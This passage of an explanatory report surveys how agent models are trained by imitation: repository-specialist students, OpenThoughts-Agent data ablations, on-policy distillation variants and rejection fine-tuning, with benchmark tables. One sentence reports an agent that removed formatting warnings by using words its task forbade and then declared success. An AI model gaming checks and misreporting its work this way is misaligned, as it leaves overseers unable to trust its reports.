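Shen and colleagues also trained students to specialize in a single codebase. They chose the three repositories with the most tasks in SWE-bench Verified: Django (231 tasks), SymPy (75) and Sphinx (44). Using GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, they trained a separate student on 8,000 trajectories from each repository, each costing about $1,300 to train. The trajectories contained none of the benchmark's issues or fixes.

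| Repository | Student, 32K | Teacher, 32K | Student, 64K | Teacher, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| SymPy | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

With a 32K context, the student scored slightly higher than its teacher on Django and SymPy. This may be because the student trained on thousands of recorded searches through the same code, so its weights can store some of what those searches found. The teacher has to explore the repository again in every task, using whatever fits in its context.

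But the lead amounts to about two tasks out of 231 on Django and fewer than two out of 75 on SymPy, and Shen and colleagues say they have low confidence in it. They also tried several ways of filtering the training data and reported the best one for each repository, apparently choosing it using the same benchmark tasks. Without filtering, the student did worse than the teacher on all three repositories. At 64K, it did worse on all three even with filtering.

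The benefit of specializing is better established. A student trained on 8,000 Django trajectories matched its teacher on Django, while one trained on 16,000 general trajectories did not. Yang and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect when 700 extra SymPy trajectories raised their model's score on recent SymPy tasks from 33.3% to 42.4%, though that is only two more tasks solved out of 22. Ai2 promotes the method for companies with private code. The teacher has no prior knowledge of such code, so the student's advantage could be larger there, but nobody has measured it yet. Django, SymPy and Sphinx are public, and the base model had probably seen their code.

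### Where the skill came from

None of SERA's cost figures include training the teachers. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report by a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University that introduces GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air, describes a long training process with a great deal of RL. The team added synthetic agent trajectories during mid-training, then built specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. They used RL to train the agent specialist on web search and software repair. For the repair tasks, they collected real GitHub issues and pull requests, ran the attempts in sandboxes and mainly used unit tests to set the reward.

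The GLM-4.5 team also used imitation. When progress from RL on agent tasks slowed, they fine-tuned a better starting model on the improved model's answers, then resumed RL on harder tasks. Later they fine-tuned one general model on millions of samples from the specialist models. GLM-4.5-Air's skill as an agent had therefore already been copied from other models at least once before SERA's student was trained to imitate it. SERA's stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, probably had similar training, but it came out after the report, so this can't be confirmed from the report.

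The 26-fold saving leaves out the cost of the RL that trained SERA's teacher models, which their developer had already paid for before releasing the weights for anyone to run. SkyRL-Agent had no stronger model to copy and improved through its own attempts.

Shen and colleagues expect a student to exceed its teacher modestly at best, and the general-purpose results fit that expectation. Students taught by GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6 did about equally well on small and medium datasets, but with more data the student of GLM-4.5-Air, the weaker teacher, leveled off first. The researchers suggest that beyond a certain point, switching to a stronger teacher helps more than generating more data. Developers at the frontier have no stronger teacher to switch to, so the researchers think RL may be necessary there.

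## OpenThoughts-Agent: what an open trajectory dataset can teach

SERA's recordings are among a growing number of agent trajectories that anyone can download. A developer can use them to train an agent by imitation without running a teacher. The main decision is then which tasks and which teacher's attempts to train on, and the OpenThoughts-Agent project ran more than 100 experiments on this question.

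### From AgentTuning to the collections of 2026

AgentTuning, one of the earliest open trajectory datasets, came out in 2023. Its tasks included household chores in a text simulation, online shopping, database queries and operating-system commands. Many later datasets taught models to call tools from a fixed list. One of these, APIGen (2024), has 60,000 trajectories and 3,673 tools, according to *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

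Later datasets put the agent in a real codebase or terminal, where it can run any command. SWE-Gym, from 2024, has 2,438 real issues from eleven Python repositories, and SWE-smith followed with planted bugs. Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal, from 2026, has 490,520 examples, though about 226,000 of them are mathematics, programming and code-repair samples added to the terminal recordings.

Most of these datasets target a single benchmark. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) investigates what kind of data produces an agent that does well on many benchmarks. The project, OpenThoughts-Agent, involved fifty researchers, many at Stanford and UC Berkeley, and the team released the data, the pipeline and the trained models.

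Raoof and colleagues tested 95 task sources, and five of AgentTuning's six task sets finished in the last eight places, with the operating-system tasks last. A student trained on those tasks solved none of the SWE-bench tasks and 0.4% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, down from 5.3% and 1.5% before training. Shopping and household chores have little to do with coding benchmarks, but operating-system commands should be close to what Terminal-Bench measures, and the researchers don't explain the result. They had a newer teacher attempt the tasks afresh, so the result reflects the tasks rather than AgentTuning's 2023 recordings.

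### Six stages and their tests

The pipeline has six stages. The team collects tasks, mixes the sources, rewrites the tasks, filters them, has a teacher attempt them, and filters the attempts. They compared options at each stage using ablations, experiments that change one part of a procedure and hold the rest fixed.

In most of these ablations, the team made 10,000 trajectories with each option and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, which took 160 GPU-hours. They then ran the fine-tuned model three times on each of three benchmarks: 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 100 similar terminal tasks called OpenThoughts-TBLite. To rank the options with equal weight on each benchmark, they calculated how many standard deviations each score was above or below that benchmark's average across options. The table gives plain averages of the three scores.

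| Stage | Options | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Task source | best and worst of 95 | 18.8% and 2.0% |
| Mixing | top four sources and top one | 18.2% and 16.7% |
| Rewriting tasks | original tasks and six kinds of rewriting | 15.6% and 12.3–15.3% |
| Filtering tasks | tasks with long GPT-5 answers and random tasks | 17.4% and 14.1% |
| Teacher | GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 18.2% and 11.9% |
| Filtering attempts | five turns or more and random, same amount of text | 18.0% and 14.5% |

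Differences of a point or two mean little here. The top source, SWE-smith, was used alone in two of the experiments, apparently with the same recipe, and the student trained on it averaged 18.8% in one and 16.7% in the other.

### Which tasks to record

The source of the tasks had the largest effect, partly because the team tried 95 sources but only five teachers, and trying more options produces a wider range of results. Still, the gap between the best and worst sources is far too large to be noise.

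No source was best on every benchmark. The student trained on SWE-smith scored 32.3% on the SWE-bench sample but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on questions from Super User, a forum about using computers, gave 13.3% on the SWE-bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench, the highest Terminal-Bench score of any source. A forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency ranked third overall. Mixing the top four sources kept most of SWE-smith's strength on SWE-bench and raised the Terminal-Bench score from 4.5% to 8.2%, while a mix of 32 sources lost about ten points on SWE-bench. A source's value also depends on the training method. A set of short programming problems that ranked 85th for imitation was the best of eight when the team added RL to an 8B model.

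Raoof and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tasks by adding constraints, making them harder or combining tasks from different sources, but no version reliably beat the originals. They describe the differences as within noise, which is fair for the overall ranking, though individual scores moved a lot. Making the tasks harder cut the SWE-bench score from 20.7% to 10.7%. Adding constraints raised it to 24.3% but lowered the Terminal-Bench score from 9.0% to 5.6%.

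The team also tried selecting tasks by the length of GPT-5's answers, as a sign of difficulty. Tasks with the longest answers beat a random selection by about three points, but tasks with the shortest answers also beat it by about two. Either the random selection was unlucky or difficulty doesn't fully explain the gains.

### Why longer attempts teach more

The best filter on the teacher's attempts removed those with fewer than five turns, where a turn is one message from the model, usually with a command. Longer attempts contain more text, so the student might have improved only because it trained on more text. To check, the team built two sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 attempts of at least five turns and the other with 14,470 attempts chosen at random. The student trained on the longer attempts scored 24.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0,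 compared with 19.3% and 7.1% for the student trained on the random set.

So the benefit doesn't come from extra text. A likely reason is that a very short attempt has no room to show the agent recovering from a mistake.

### The strongest model was the worst teacher

To compare teachers, the team gave the same tasks to five models and trained a student on each model's attempts. The open-weight teachers were GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 from Zhipu AI, and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which Raoof and colleagues say is the strongest of the five on these benchmarks. The second column gives the teacher's own score where they report one, and the others give the student's scores.

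| Teacher | Teacher's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Student, SWE-bench sample | Student, TBLite | Student, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 32.7% | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.1% | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | – | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |

The team chose GLM-4.7 as the teacher, but its first place is uncertain. By plain average, Kimi K2.5 is slightly ahead, at 18.6% versus 18.2%, with GLM-5 in between. GPT-5.3-Codex is much more clearly last, since its student did worst on all three benchmarks, usually by a wide margin.

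Shen and colleagues found something similar when GLM-4.5-Air taught their student better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a study of how to clean up recordings of coding agents, gives another example. GLM-5 solved 35% of its training tasks and Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 30%. Yet with ordinary filtering, a 32B student of GLM-5 scored 38.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while a student of the Qwen model scored 39.6%. But on SWE-bench Lite, GLM-5's student was ahead by about three points.

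Raoof and colleagues don't offer an explanation, but earlier results suggest a few. One is that the training data lacks the teacher's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't reveal for its commercial models. SERA's student did much worse without its teacher's reasoning, but this may matter less here because the 8B students trained in a mode without separate reasoning text. A very capable model may also solve tasks in fewer steps and with fewer mistakes, so its attempts show less searching and recovery. Or the strong teacher may be too hard for an 8B model to copy, which is the misspecification problem. Comparing the lengths of the teachers' attempts and repeating the test with a larger student would help to separate these explanations.

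Whatever the cause, the best teachers in this test were open-weight models, so a developer who followed the recipe would not have needed a commercial frontier model as a teacher.

### From 10,000 trajectories to 100,000

To make a larger set, the team first had the teacher attempt the same tasks more often, but the gains stopped at about 31,600 trajectories. Adding sources didn't reliably help either. Eight sources did slightly better than four, but sixteen did worse on every benchmark.

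Rewriting the questions was the step that worked, although it had failed at the smaller scale. The Tezos forum supplied only 997 questions, so a large set repeated each of them many times. The team used a language model to turn them into more than 21,000 versions, without adding any new underlying problems. A 32B student trained on the resulting 100,000 trajectories scored 55.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A student trained on a set of the same size from the same four sources, apparently without the rewriting, scored 45.3% and 21.7%. The team also changed how often each task was sampled, so rewriting may not explain the whole gain. Still, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about the other ablations, because a choice that makes no difference with 10,000 trajectories and an 8B student may matter with ten times the data and a larger model.

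### The 32B models compared

The team called the final student OpenThinkerAgent-32B and compared it with other models that started from Qwen3-32B. The seven benchmarks were the full SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and five that the team had set aside until it finished the recipe. Those five cover code editing in several languages, function calling, clinical records, general research questions and financial filings.

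| Model | Method | Training examples | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | SFT | 100,000 | 54.0% | 26.2% | 44.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | SFT | 264,000 | 41.9% | 25.1% | 40.9% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | SFT | 18,000 | 51.0% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| SERA-32B | SFT | 25,000 | 49.4% | 9.7% | 28.1% |
| SA-SWE-32B | RL | 4,500 | 39.4% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
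| DeepSWE-Preview | RL | 4,500 | 42.2% | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | – | 29.1% | 7.5% | 22.8% |

SA-SWE-32B is the model from the SkyRL-Agent project. Judging by the last column, imitation added up to 22 points to the base model and RL added about four. However, this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, for several reasons.

The first is that OpenThinkerAgent-32B learned from a strong teacher, GLM-4.7, while the RL models had none to copy. GLM-4.7 averaged 55.7% on the same seven benchmarks, though the version tested was less compressed than the one that generated the training trajectories. OpenThinkerAgent-32B closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen3-32B's score and GLM-4.7's.

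The amount and variety of the training tasks differ as well. The RL figure of 4,500 counts tasks, which the model attempts many times during training, while the SFT figures count finished recordings. Both RL models trained to repair code, which is only a small part of what the seven benchmarks measure. SERA-32B, which also trained only on changes to code repositories but by imitation, averages barely a point more than the RL models. Much of OpenThinkerAgent-32B's lead in the last column therefore seems to come from the breadth of its data, though it also leads the RL models by 12 to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, the task they trained for.

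The base model also limits how well the trained agent performs. The claim that OpenThinkerAgent-32B is the best model of its size with open training data covers only models built on Qwen3 or earlier. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and smaller model from Alibaba, averaged 57.8% without any of this training. A developer could gain more by switching to Qwen3.5-27B than by following the whole recipe, although Alibaba doesn't publish its training data.

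### Failed attempts and bad steps

The OpenThoughts-Agent recipe has no step that checks whether the teacher succeeded. SERA's main model was also trained on unverified attempts. Two other studies from 2026 looked more closely at how failed attempts or steps affect the student.

Cheng and colleagues built their tasks from "agent skills", which are instruction files that people write for agents and share online. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, made 5,723 attempts, at a cost of $0.17 each including the tasks and environments. About 60% of them failed the automatic tests, and the team trained on all of them anyway. They then tried alternatives and measured the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

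| Training data | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,700 attempts | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| 2,300 attempts, successes and failures | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| 2,300 attempts, successes only | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All attempts, with training to make the failures less likely | 9.0% | 14.6% |

The second and third rows are the important comparison because they contain the same number of attempts. Keeping some failures did better at both sizes, but the difference was only two tasks for each student on a benchmark of just 89. The evidence for keeping all the attempts is stronger, with a difference of five tasks for each student, though that comparison also involves more data.

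Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why failures might help: they come from harder tasks, and they contain more examples of correcting errors. They add that many of the failures weren't really failures. Four language models read 300 of the failed attempts, and in 67.7% of them a majority judged that the agent had completed the task. The tests may have been too strict, or the judges too lenient. The same paper describes an agent that removed formatting warnings by swapping in words the task had forbidden, then declared success. A judge that reads only the transcript could easily miss such a mistake.

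*From Patches to Trajectories* seems to suggest the opposite, arguing that even successful attempts contain steps a student shouldn't copy. In recordings of GLM-5, 9.3% of attempts that passed the tests used all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally, and 8.6% of file views showed something the agent had already seen.

The remedy uses the fix that a developer wrote for each issue. A language model reads the fix and lists what an agent would need to find out or do along the way, typically about 18 items. The teacher then works through the task without seeing the fix. Every few steps, the software compares several continuations, some with one step rewritten to reach the next item on the list, and keeps the shortest one that makes enough progress. A rewritten step may refer only to files and facts that have already come up in the attempt. Finally, the software discards any attempt whose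 patch fails the tests.

With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher, this raised a 32B student's score on SWE-bench Verified to 50.4%, from 39.6% when the student trained only on attempts that passed. When the researchers cut the cleaned set to the same size as the set of passing attempts, the student scored 42.4%. Better steps therefore account for roughly three of the eleven points, and for less than one point when GLM-5 was the teacher. The rest came from adding attempts at tasks that the teacher had failed to solve without help. Some of that gain reflects the larger dataset, but it also supports the idea that discarding failures hurts mainly because it discards the hard tasks.

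The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to. In both, as with SERA, passing the final test is a poor guide to what a student can learn from an attempt, and a bad guess does as much harm in a successful attempt as in a failed one. Cheng and colleagues accept some bad steps to keep the hard tasks. The method in *From Patches to Trajectories* keeps the hard tasks and repairs the bad steps, but it needs a known fix for each task.

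Its preference for short attempts is also compatible with the five-turn filter in OpenThoughts-Agent, because the filter removes nearly trivial attempts, while the cleaning shortened attempts from about 66 steps to 57, mainly by cutting repetition.

It is harder to settle the disagreement over whether giving the teacher hidden guidance harms the student. Cheng and colleagues gave their teacher written guidance for each task, then removed it from the training data. The guidance raised the teacher's success rate from 27.6% to 39.6%, but it could also have led the teacher to take steps that nothing in the recording justifies. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, allowing such steps lowered the 32B student's score by 7.2 points. Cheng and colleagues found that students did better when the guidance was removed than when it was left in, but they didn't compare either with training on attempts made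 without guidance, which would show whether the hidden guidance did any damage.

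## On-policy distillation: a teacher corrects the student's own attempts

The SERA and OpenThoughts-Agent students learned from finished recordings, so they saw only situations that a teacher had reached. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's remedy to language models: the student makes the attempts and a teacher model marks them. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the current version of the model in training.) For an agent, one round goes like this:

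1. The student attempts a task in a live environment, and the software notes the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the trajectory and returns the probability it would have given each of those tokens. It takes no actions itself.
3. The software compares the two probabilities, which gives every token a positive or negative signal.
4. A training step makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. The student then makes new attempts with its new weights.

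### One token, worked through

The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum is over the possible next tokens x, where p is the student's probability for x and q is the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the student in the calendar example has edited the date function, and its only plausible next commands are to submit the patch or to run the tests first. The student gives these probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58.

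The software can work from the token that the student actually wrote, using log q − log p as the signal. If the student submits, the signal is log(0.2/0.7), or −1.25, and training makes submitting less likely. If it runs the tests, the signal is log(0.8/0.3), or +0.98, and training makes testing more likely. Weighted by how often the student would write each command, the signals average −0.58, which is the divergence with its sign reversed. The full update is proportional to

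Σ (log q(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)) · ∇ log p(yₜ)

This is the policy-gradient formula from RL with a different quantity in place of the reward. In RL on agent tasks, the whole attempt typically gets one number, based on whether it worked. Here every token gets its own number, which measures agreement with the teacher, so nobody has to run the hidden test. But a student could agree with its teacher at every token and still submit a patch that fails. Unlike a task reward, the signal also fades. Once the student's probability of submitting has fallen to 0.2, both signals are zero, whereas RL would keep favoring whichever command led to more passing patches.

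*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a student that got a trick question wrong because it did arithmetic on ice cubes in a frying pan without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer, which is all a verifier would have checked, got no penalty because it followed predictably from everything before it.

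To implement the method, the company replaced the reward term in its existing RL program with the negative divergence. It says this can be a one-line change in RL programs that already penalize drift from a reference model. The same update can also be derived as supervised learning, by treating the student's text as fixed and reducing the divergence at each position with ordinary gradient descent. In the two-command example, both derivations give the same average push, about −0.47, on the raw score that the model converts into its probability of submitting.

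The two match because each token's update depends only on that token's own signal, so the method as usually run is imitation carried out with RL software. Thinking Machines chose to run it this way after finding no benefit from also counting the signals on later tokens. Counting them would reward the student for steering toward situations where it is likely to agree with the teacher, which would make the method closer to RL in substance.

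### From summarizing news to a tenth of the cost of RL

On-policy distillation predates its use for agents. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) described distillation as imitation learning with an expert who can be consulted, citing DAgger. Its method, "generalized knowledge distillation", can vary the share of training text that the student writes itself, from none to all, with the rest coming from a fixed dataset. It can also vary the measure of divergence between student and teacher. The students tested were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. When the students wrote all the text, they improved 2.1 times as much on summarization as with older distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems.

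This early paper also gave a formula for combining imitation of the teacher with RL on a task reward, in which a single number between 0 and 1 sets the balance, from pure imitation to pure RL.

The method became popular after the Qwen team at Alibaba reported in 2025 how much computing it took. Thinking Machines reprints the figures, which compare two ways of improving a model already trained on a teacher's recorded outputs. The comparison uses two tests: AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

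| Further training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better for a tenth of the computation. As with SERA, though, the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

Thinking Machines then ran its own version. It fine-tuned an 8B model on 400,000 recorded answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The company estimates that this cost 9 to 30 times less than continuing with SFT. It never ran the additional SFT, but extrapolated to about 2 million recorded answers, assuming the trend would hold. The estimate is 9 times if the cost of generating the recorded answers is excluded and 30 times if it is included. The comparison with RL uses the Qwen team's run and an estimate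 of what an equivalent amount of SFT would cost.

### Merging specialists

By mid-2026 several leading open models relied on on-policy distillation, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of their technical reports. It lists DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Most of these labs use on-policy distillation to combine or restore skills rather than to shrink a large model. RL in one field tends to damage skills the model learned in another. So DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, first with SFT and then with RL, and afterwards distills all the specialists into one model, using that model's own attempts. Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten such teachers. The teachers usually have the same base model and size as the student. GLM-5 uses an earlier version of itself as the teacher, to restore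 abilities that faded over successive rounds of RL.

Some developers use the same model as both teacher and student. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer 2.5 model by adding a hint about the desired behavior to the context. It then uses the model with the hint as the teacher for the same model without it.

For models that merge specialists, on-policy distillation is the last step of a training process that uses a lot of RL. That step has a student and teachers but no task reward, so examining it alone would not reveal the earlier RL.

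### Why the teacher's marks get worse

These reports mostly give the method's results on mathematics, code and general skills. Agents are harder to train this way because each action changes what the student sees next. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tested the method on three text environments: household chores in ALFWorld, school science experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop. They measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is higher when the teacher assigns that text a lower probability. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to the teacher giving each of the student's tokens a probability of one in four.

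Perplexity rose from turn to turn, and it fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. Li and colleagues attribute this to the same covariate shift that sent the kart off the track. In theory, DAgger's expert could label any situation correctly. But a language model used as a teacher also learned from data, and it has seen few of the situations that a student reaches after going wrong, so its advice is least reliable when the student most needs it.

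The perplexity measurement alone doesn't prove this. Average surprise is the sum of the student's uncertainty and its divergence from the teacher, so it can rise just because the student has become more uncertain. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) found in *ATOD* that, on ALFWorld, the student diverged from the teacher more on early turns than on late ones, but remained uncertain on the late ones.

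*State-OPD* (2026) tests the advice more directly. It returned ALFWorld to situations that a 4B student had reached and let a 32B teacher finish the task. The teacher saw either everything the student had written or only the student's actions and the environment's replies. Hiding the student's reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 0.8 percentage points in early situations and by 20.3 points in late ones. So the teacher does give worse guidance later on, and much of the decline comes from reading the student's mistaken reasoning.

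### Letting the teacher take some turns

Li and colleagues' remedy, Guided On-Policy Distillation, randomly picks either the teacher or the student to take each turn, and both work from a shared history. The probability of picking the teacher starts at 1 and declines along a curve, to about 0.85 at 20% of the way through training, 0.5 at 40%, about 0.15 at 60%, and zero from 80% onwards. Training therefore begins much like SFT on a teacher's trajectories and ends as ordinary on-policy distillation.

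The loss depends on which model acted. On the student's turns it is the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not. On the teacher's turns it is the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula and penalizes the student for giving too little probability to what the teacher wrote. Using each loss on the other model's turns cut the 1.7B student's success rate from 19.9% to 15.5%.

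The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had no extra training on these tasks. The table gives average success rates across the three environments, counting ALFWorld twice, once for familiar rooms and once for unfamiliar ones.

| Student | Untrained | Plain distillation | Guided | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% | 27.7% |
| 1.7B | 6.6% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 17.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% | 27.7% |

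Guidance added about four points at every student size. For the 4B student, the gain over plain distillation was 5.7 points in familiar ALFWorld rooms, 3.0 in unfamiliar ones, 4.0 on ScienceWorld and about 4.3 on WebShop. Li and colleagues note that this student surpassed its teacher. It did so on the score that gives partial credit (42.6 against 41.4 out of 100), but it fully completed a smaller share of tasks than the teacher except on ScienceWorld, where it solved 11.5% and the teacher 7.3%.

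Phasing the teacher out seems to be essential. When the researchers kept its share of turns fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%, the 1.7B student succeeded 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of the time, no better than with plain distillation. The student's partial-credit score rose as the teacher's share increased. The researchers suggest that a student that always has help learns to copy the middle of a task but not to recover and finish alone.

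Other groups saw smaller gains when they ran the method as a baseline for their own. In *State-OPD*, which used a 32B teacher and one training run per setting, the method beat plain distillation for a 1.7B student, 20.4% to 18.9%, but did worse for a 4B student, 25.2% to 26.1%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, averaged three runs and found gains over plain distillation of 0.7 points on ALFWorld, 2.8 on ScienceWorld and 6.3 on WebShop. The WebShop gain means little because the results had a standard deviation of 9.6 points between runs. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these retests probably understate its benefit. Even so, a gain of four points looks like the upper end of what to expect. None of these groups tested software tasks, where attempts run far longer than the 30 or so turns typical of these tests.

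### Bringing the task outcome back in

Plain on-policy distillation assumes that a student should do whatever its teacher would do. To test this, Zhang and colleagues twice restored the environment to the same point in the student's attempt and let the student continue, once from its own action and once from the teacher's. Among the fifth of decisions where teacher and student disagreed most, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. The harmful changes were more common on WebShop, and the helpful ones on ScienceWorld.

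The teacher's action was often good only for the teacher. In another comparison on the same decisions, the teacher could usually finish the task after its own action, but the student rarely could, in 20.6% of cases. The teacher's action may lead to a situation that the student can't handle.

Their method, Outcome-Guided On-Policy Distillation, runs this paired test during training, on at most one turn per attempt. If the student fails with its own action but succeeds with the teacher's, the method gives more weight to the teacher's signal on that turn. Fewer than 1% of turns qualify. With a 32B teacher and a 1.7B student, success rose from 28.0% to 45.7% on WebShop and from 13.0% to 16.6% on ScienceWorld. Each training step took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. Part of the gain comes from other changes to the weighting. When the researchers raised the weight of suspect turns without checking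 outcomes, the student reached 35.0% on WebShop and 14.9% on ScienceWorld, so the check added about 11 points on WebShop and fewer than two on ScienceWorld.

In this method the outcome never tells the student what to do. It only decides how loudly the teacher speaks. Tan and colleagues go further and add an ordinary reward. Each token's signal is a weighted sum:

signal = κ · (teacher's signal) + ρ · (reward signal)

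The reward signal comes from GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Early in training, κ is large and the student mostly follows the teacher. As κ shrinks and ρ grows, the student increasingly follows the reward. The table gives average success on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of questions that require searching for answers. All the methods ran for 150 steps.

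| Student | Untrained | RL alone | Distillation alone | Both (ATOD) | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.7% | 33.2% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 68.9% |
| 1.7B | 15.6% | 40.3% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| 4B | 19.2% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 71.1% | 68.9% |

Distillation did far better than RL alone for the two smaller students, and the two methods tied at 4B. A weak model rarely succeeds, so RL has few successes to learn from, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. All of these teachers had already been trained with RL on the same tasks. The smaller students' teacher was a 4B model with the same scores as the 4B student in the "RL alone" column. The table therefore shows that a small model can copy what a larger one learned by RL much faster than it can learn the same thing through its own RL training.

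The combined method beat distillation alone by about 3 to 7 points and the teachers by about 2 on average. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are all consistent with a test set of 128 tasks. On a set that size, 2 points is fewer than three tasks, so it's unclear whether the students surpassed their teachers. In principle, only the reward could take students much beyond their teachers, since distillation only trains students to match them.

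On-policy distillation needs more infrastructure than SFT. In *Act First, Reason Later* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each training run used eight GPUs: four for the student's attempts, two for the teacher's scoring and two for updating the weights. Plain distillation of a 0.6B student on ALFWorld took 4.2 hours and raised its success rate from under 1% to about 60%. The environments had to run throughout, as in RL, but the loss needed no verifier. The developer also needs the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student chose, which is easiest when the teacher is from the same family as the student and is either an open model or the developer's own.

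### Fine-tuning on a model's own successes

Rejection fine-tuning also trains a model on its own attempts, but it uses a verifier instead of a teacher and trains with ordinary SFT on the successful attempts. Chongli Qin and Jost Tobias Springenberg argued in 2025 that this is still a form of RL, with a reward of 1 for successful attempts and 0 for the rest.

At the first training step, SFT on the successful attempts computes the same sum as the policy-gradient formula with the raw reward as the weight. Two of the eight attempts at the calendar bug passed, so the formula adds up ∇ log p for those two and multiplies the six failures by zero. Subtracting the average reward, as standard RL does, wouldn't change the expected direction of the gradient.

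After that step the model has changed and the recorded attempts are out of date. RL would collect new ones. SFT carries on with the old file, and the link between the two becomes an inequality. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Applied to each recorded attempt, this gives

success rate ≥ average of r · (1 + log(p_new / p_old))

Here p_old is the probability of the attempt under the model that made it, and p_new is its probability under the model being trained. Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the log-probability of the successful attempts, and SFT increases it. Fine-tuning on successes therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate.

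Suppose a model solves a task 25% of the time, always in the same way, and the floor on its success rate also starts at 25%. When training has doubled the probability of the successful attempt, the true success rate is 50% and the floor is 42%. When the true rate reaches 100%, the floor is only 60%. The gap widens as the model keeps training on old attempts. Collecting new attempts after every round closes it, and many short rounds come close to plain RL.

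The argument is sound, but it also applies beyond self-training, because the inequality doesn't require the model to have made the attempts itself. A teacher could have made them, though the floor is then usually much lower. By this reasoning, Yang and colleagues were also doing a weak form of RL when they kept the 36% of Claude's attempts that passed the tests. If a developer keeps every attempt, the reward is always 1 and all SFT counts as RL, which would make the term useless. The argument has force because filtering puts information about which attempts worked into the model's weights.

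### Where a rule could draw the line

A rule restricting RL on agent tasks could define RL by whether the student makes the attempts, by whether their success affects training, or by both. The table sorts the methods covered so far by these two criteria.

| Method | Model trains on its own attempts | Task outcome affects training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on unchecked teacher recordings (SERA) | no | no |
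| SFT on teacher recordings that passed tests (SWE-smith) | no | yes |
| Plain or guided on-policy distillation | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | yes | yes |
| Distillation with outcomes added (Zhang and colleagues, ATOD) | yes | yes |
| RL on agent tasks | yes | yes |

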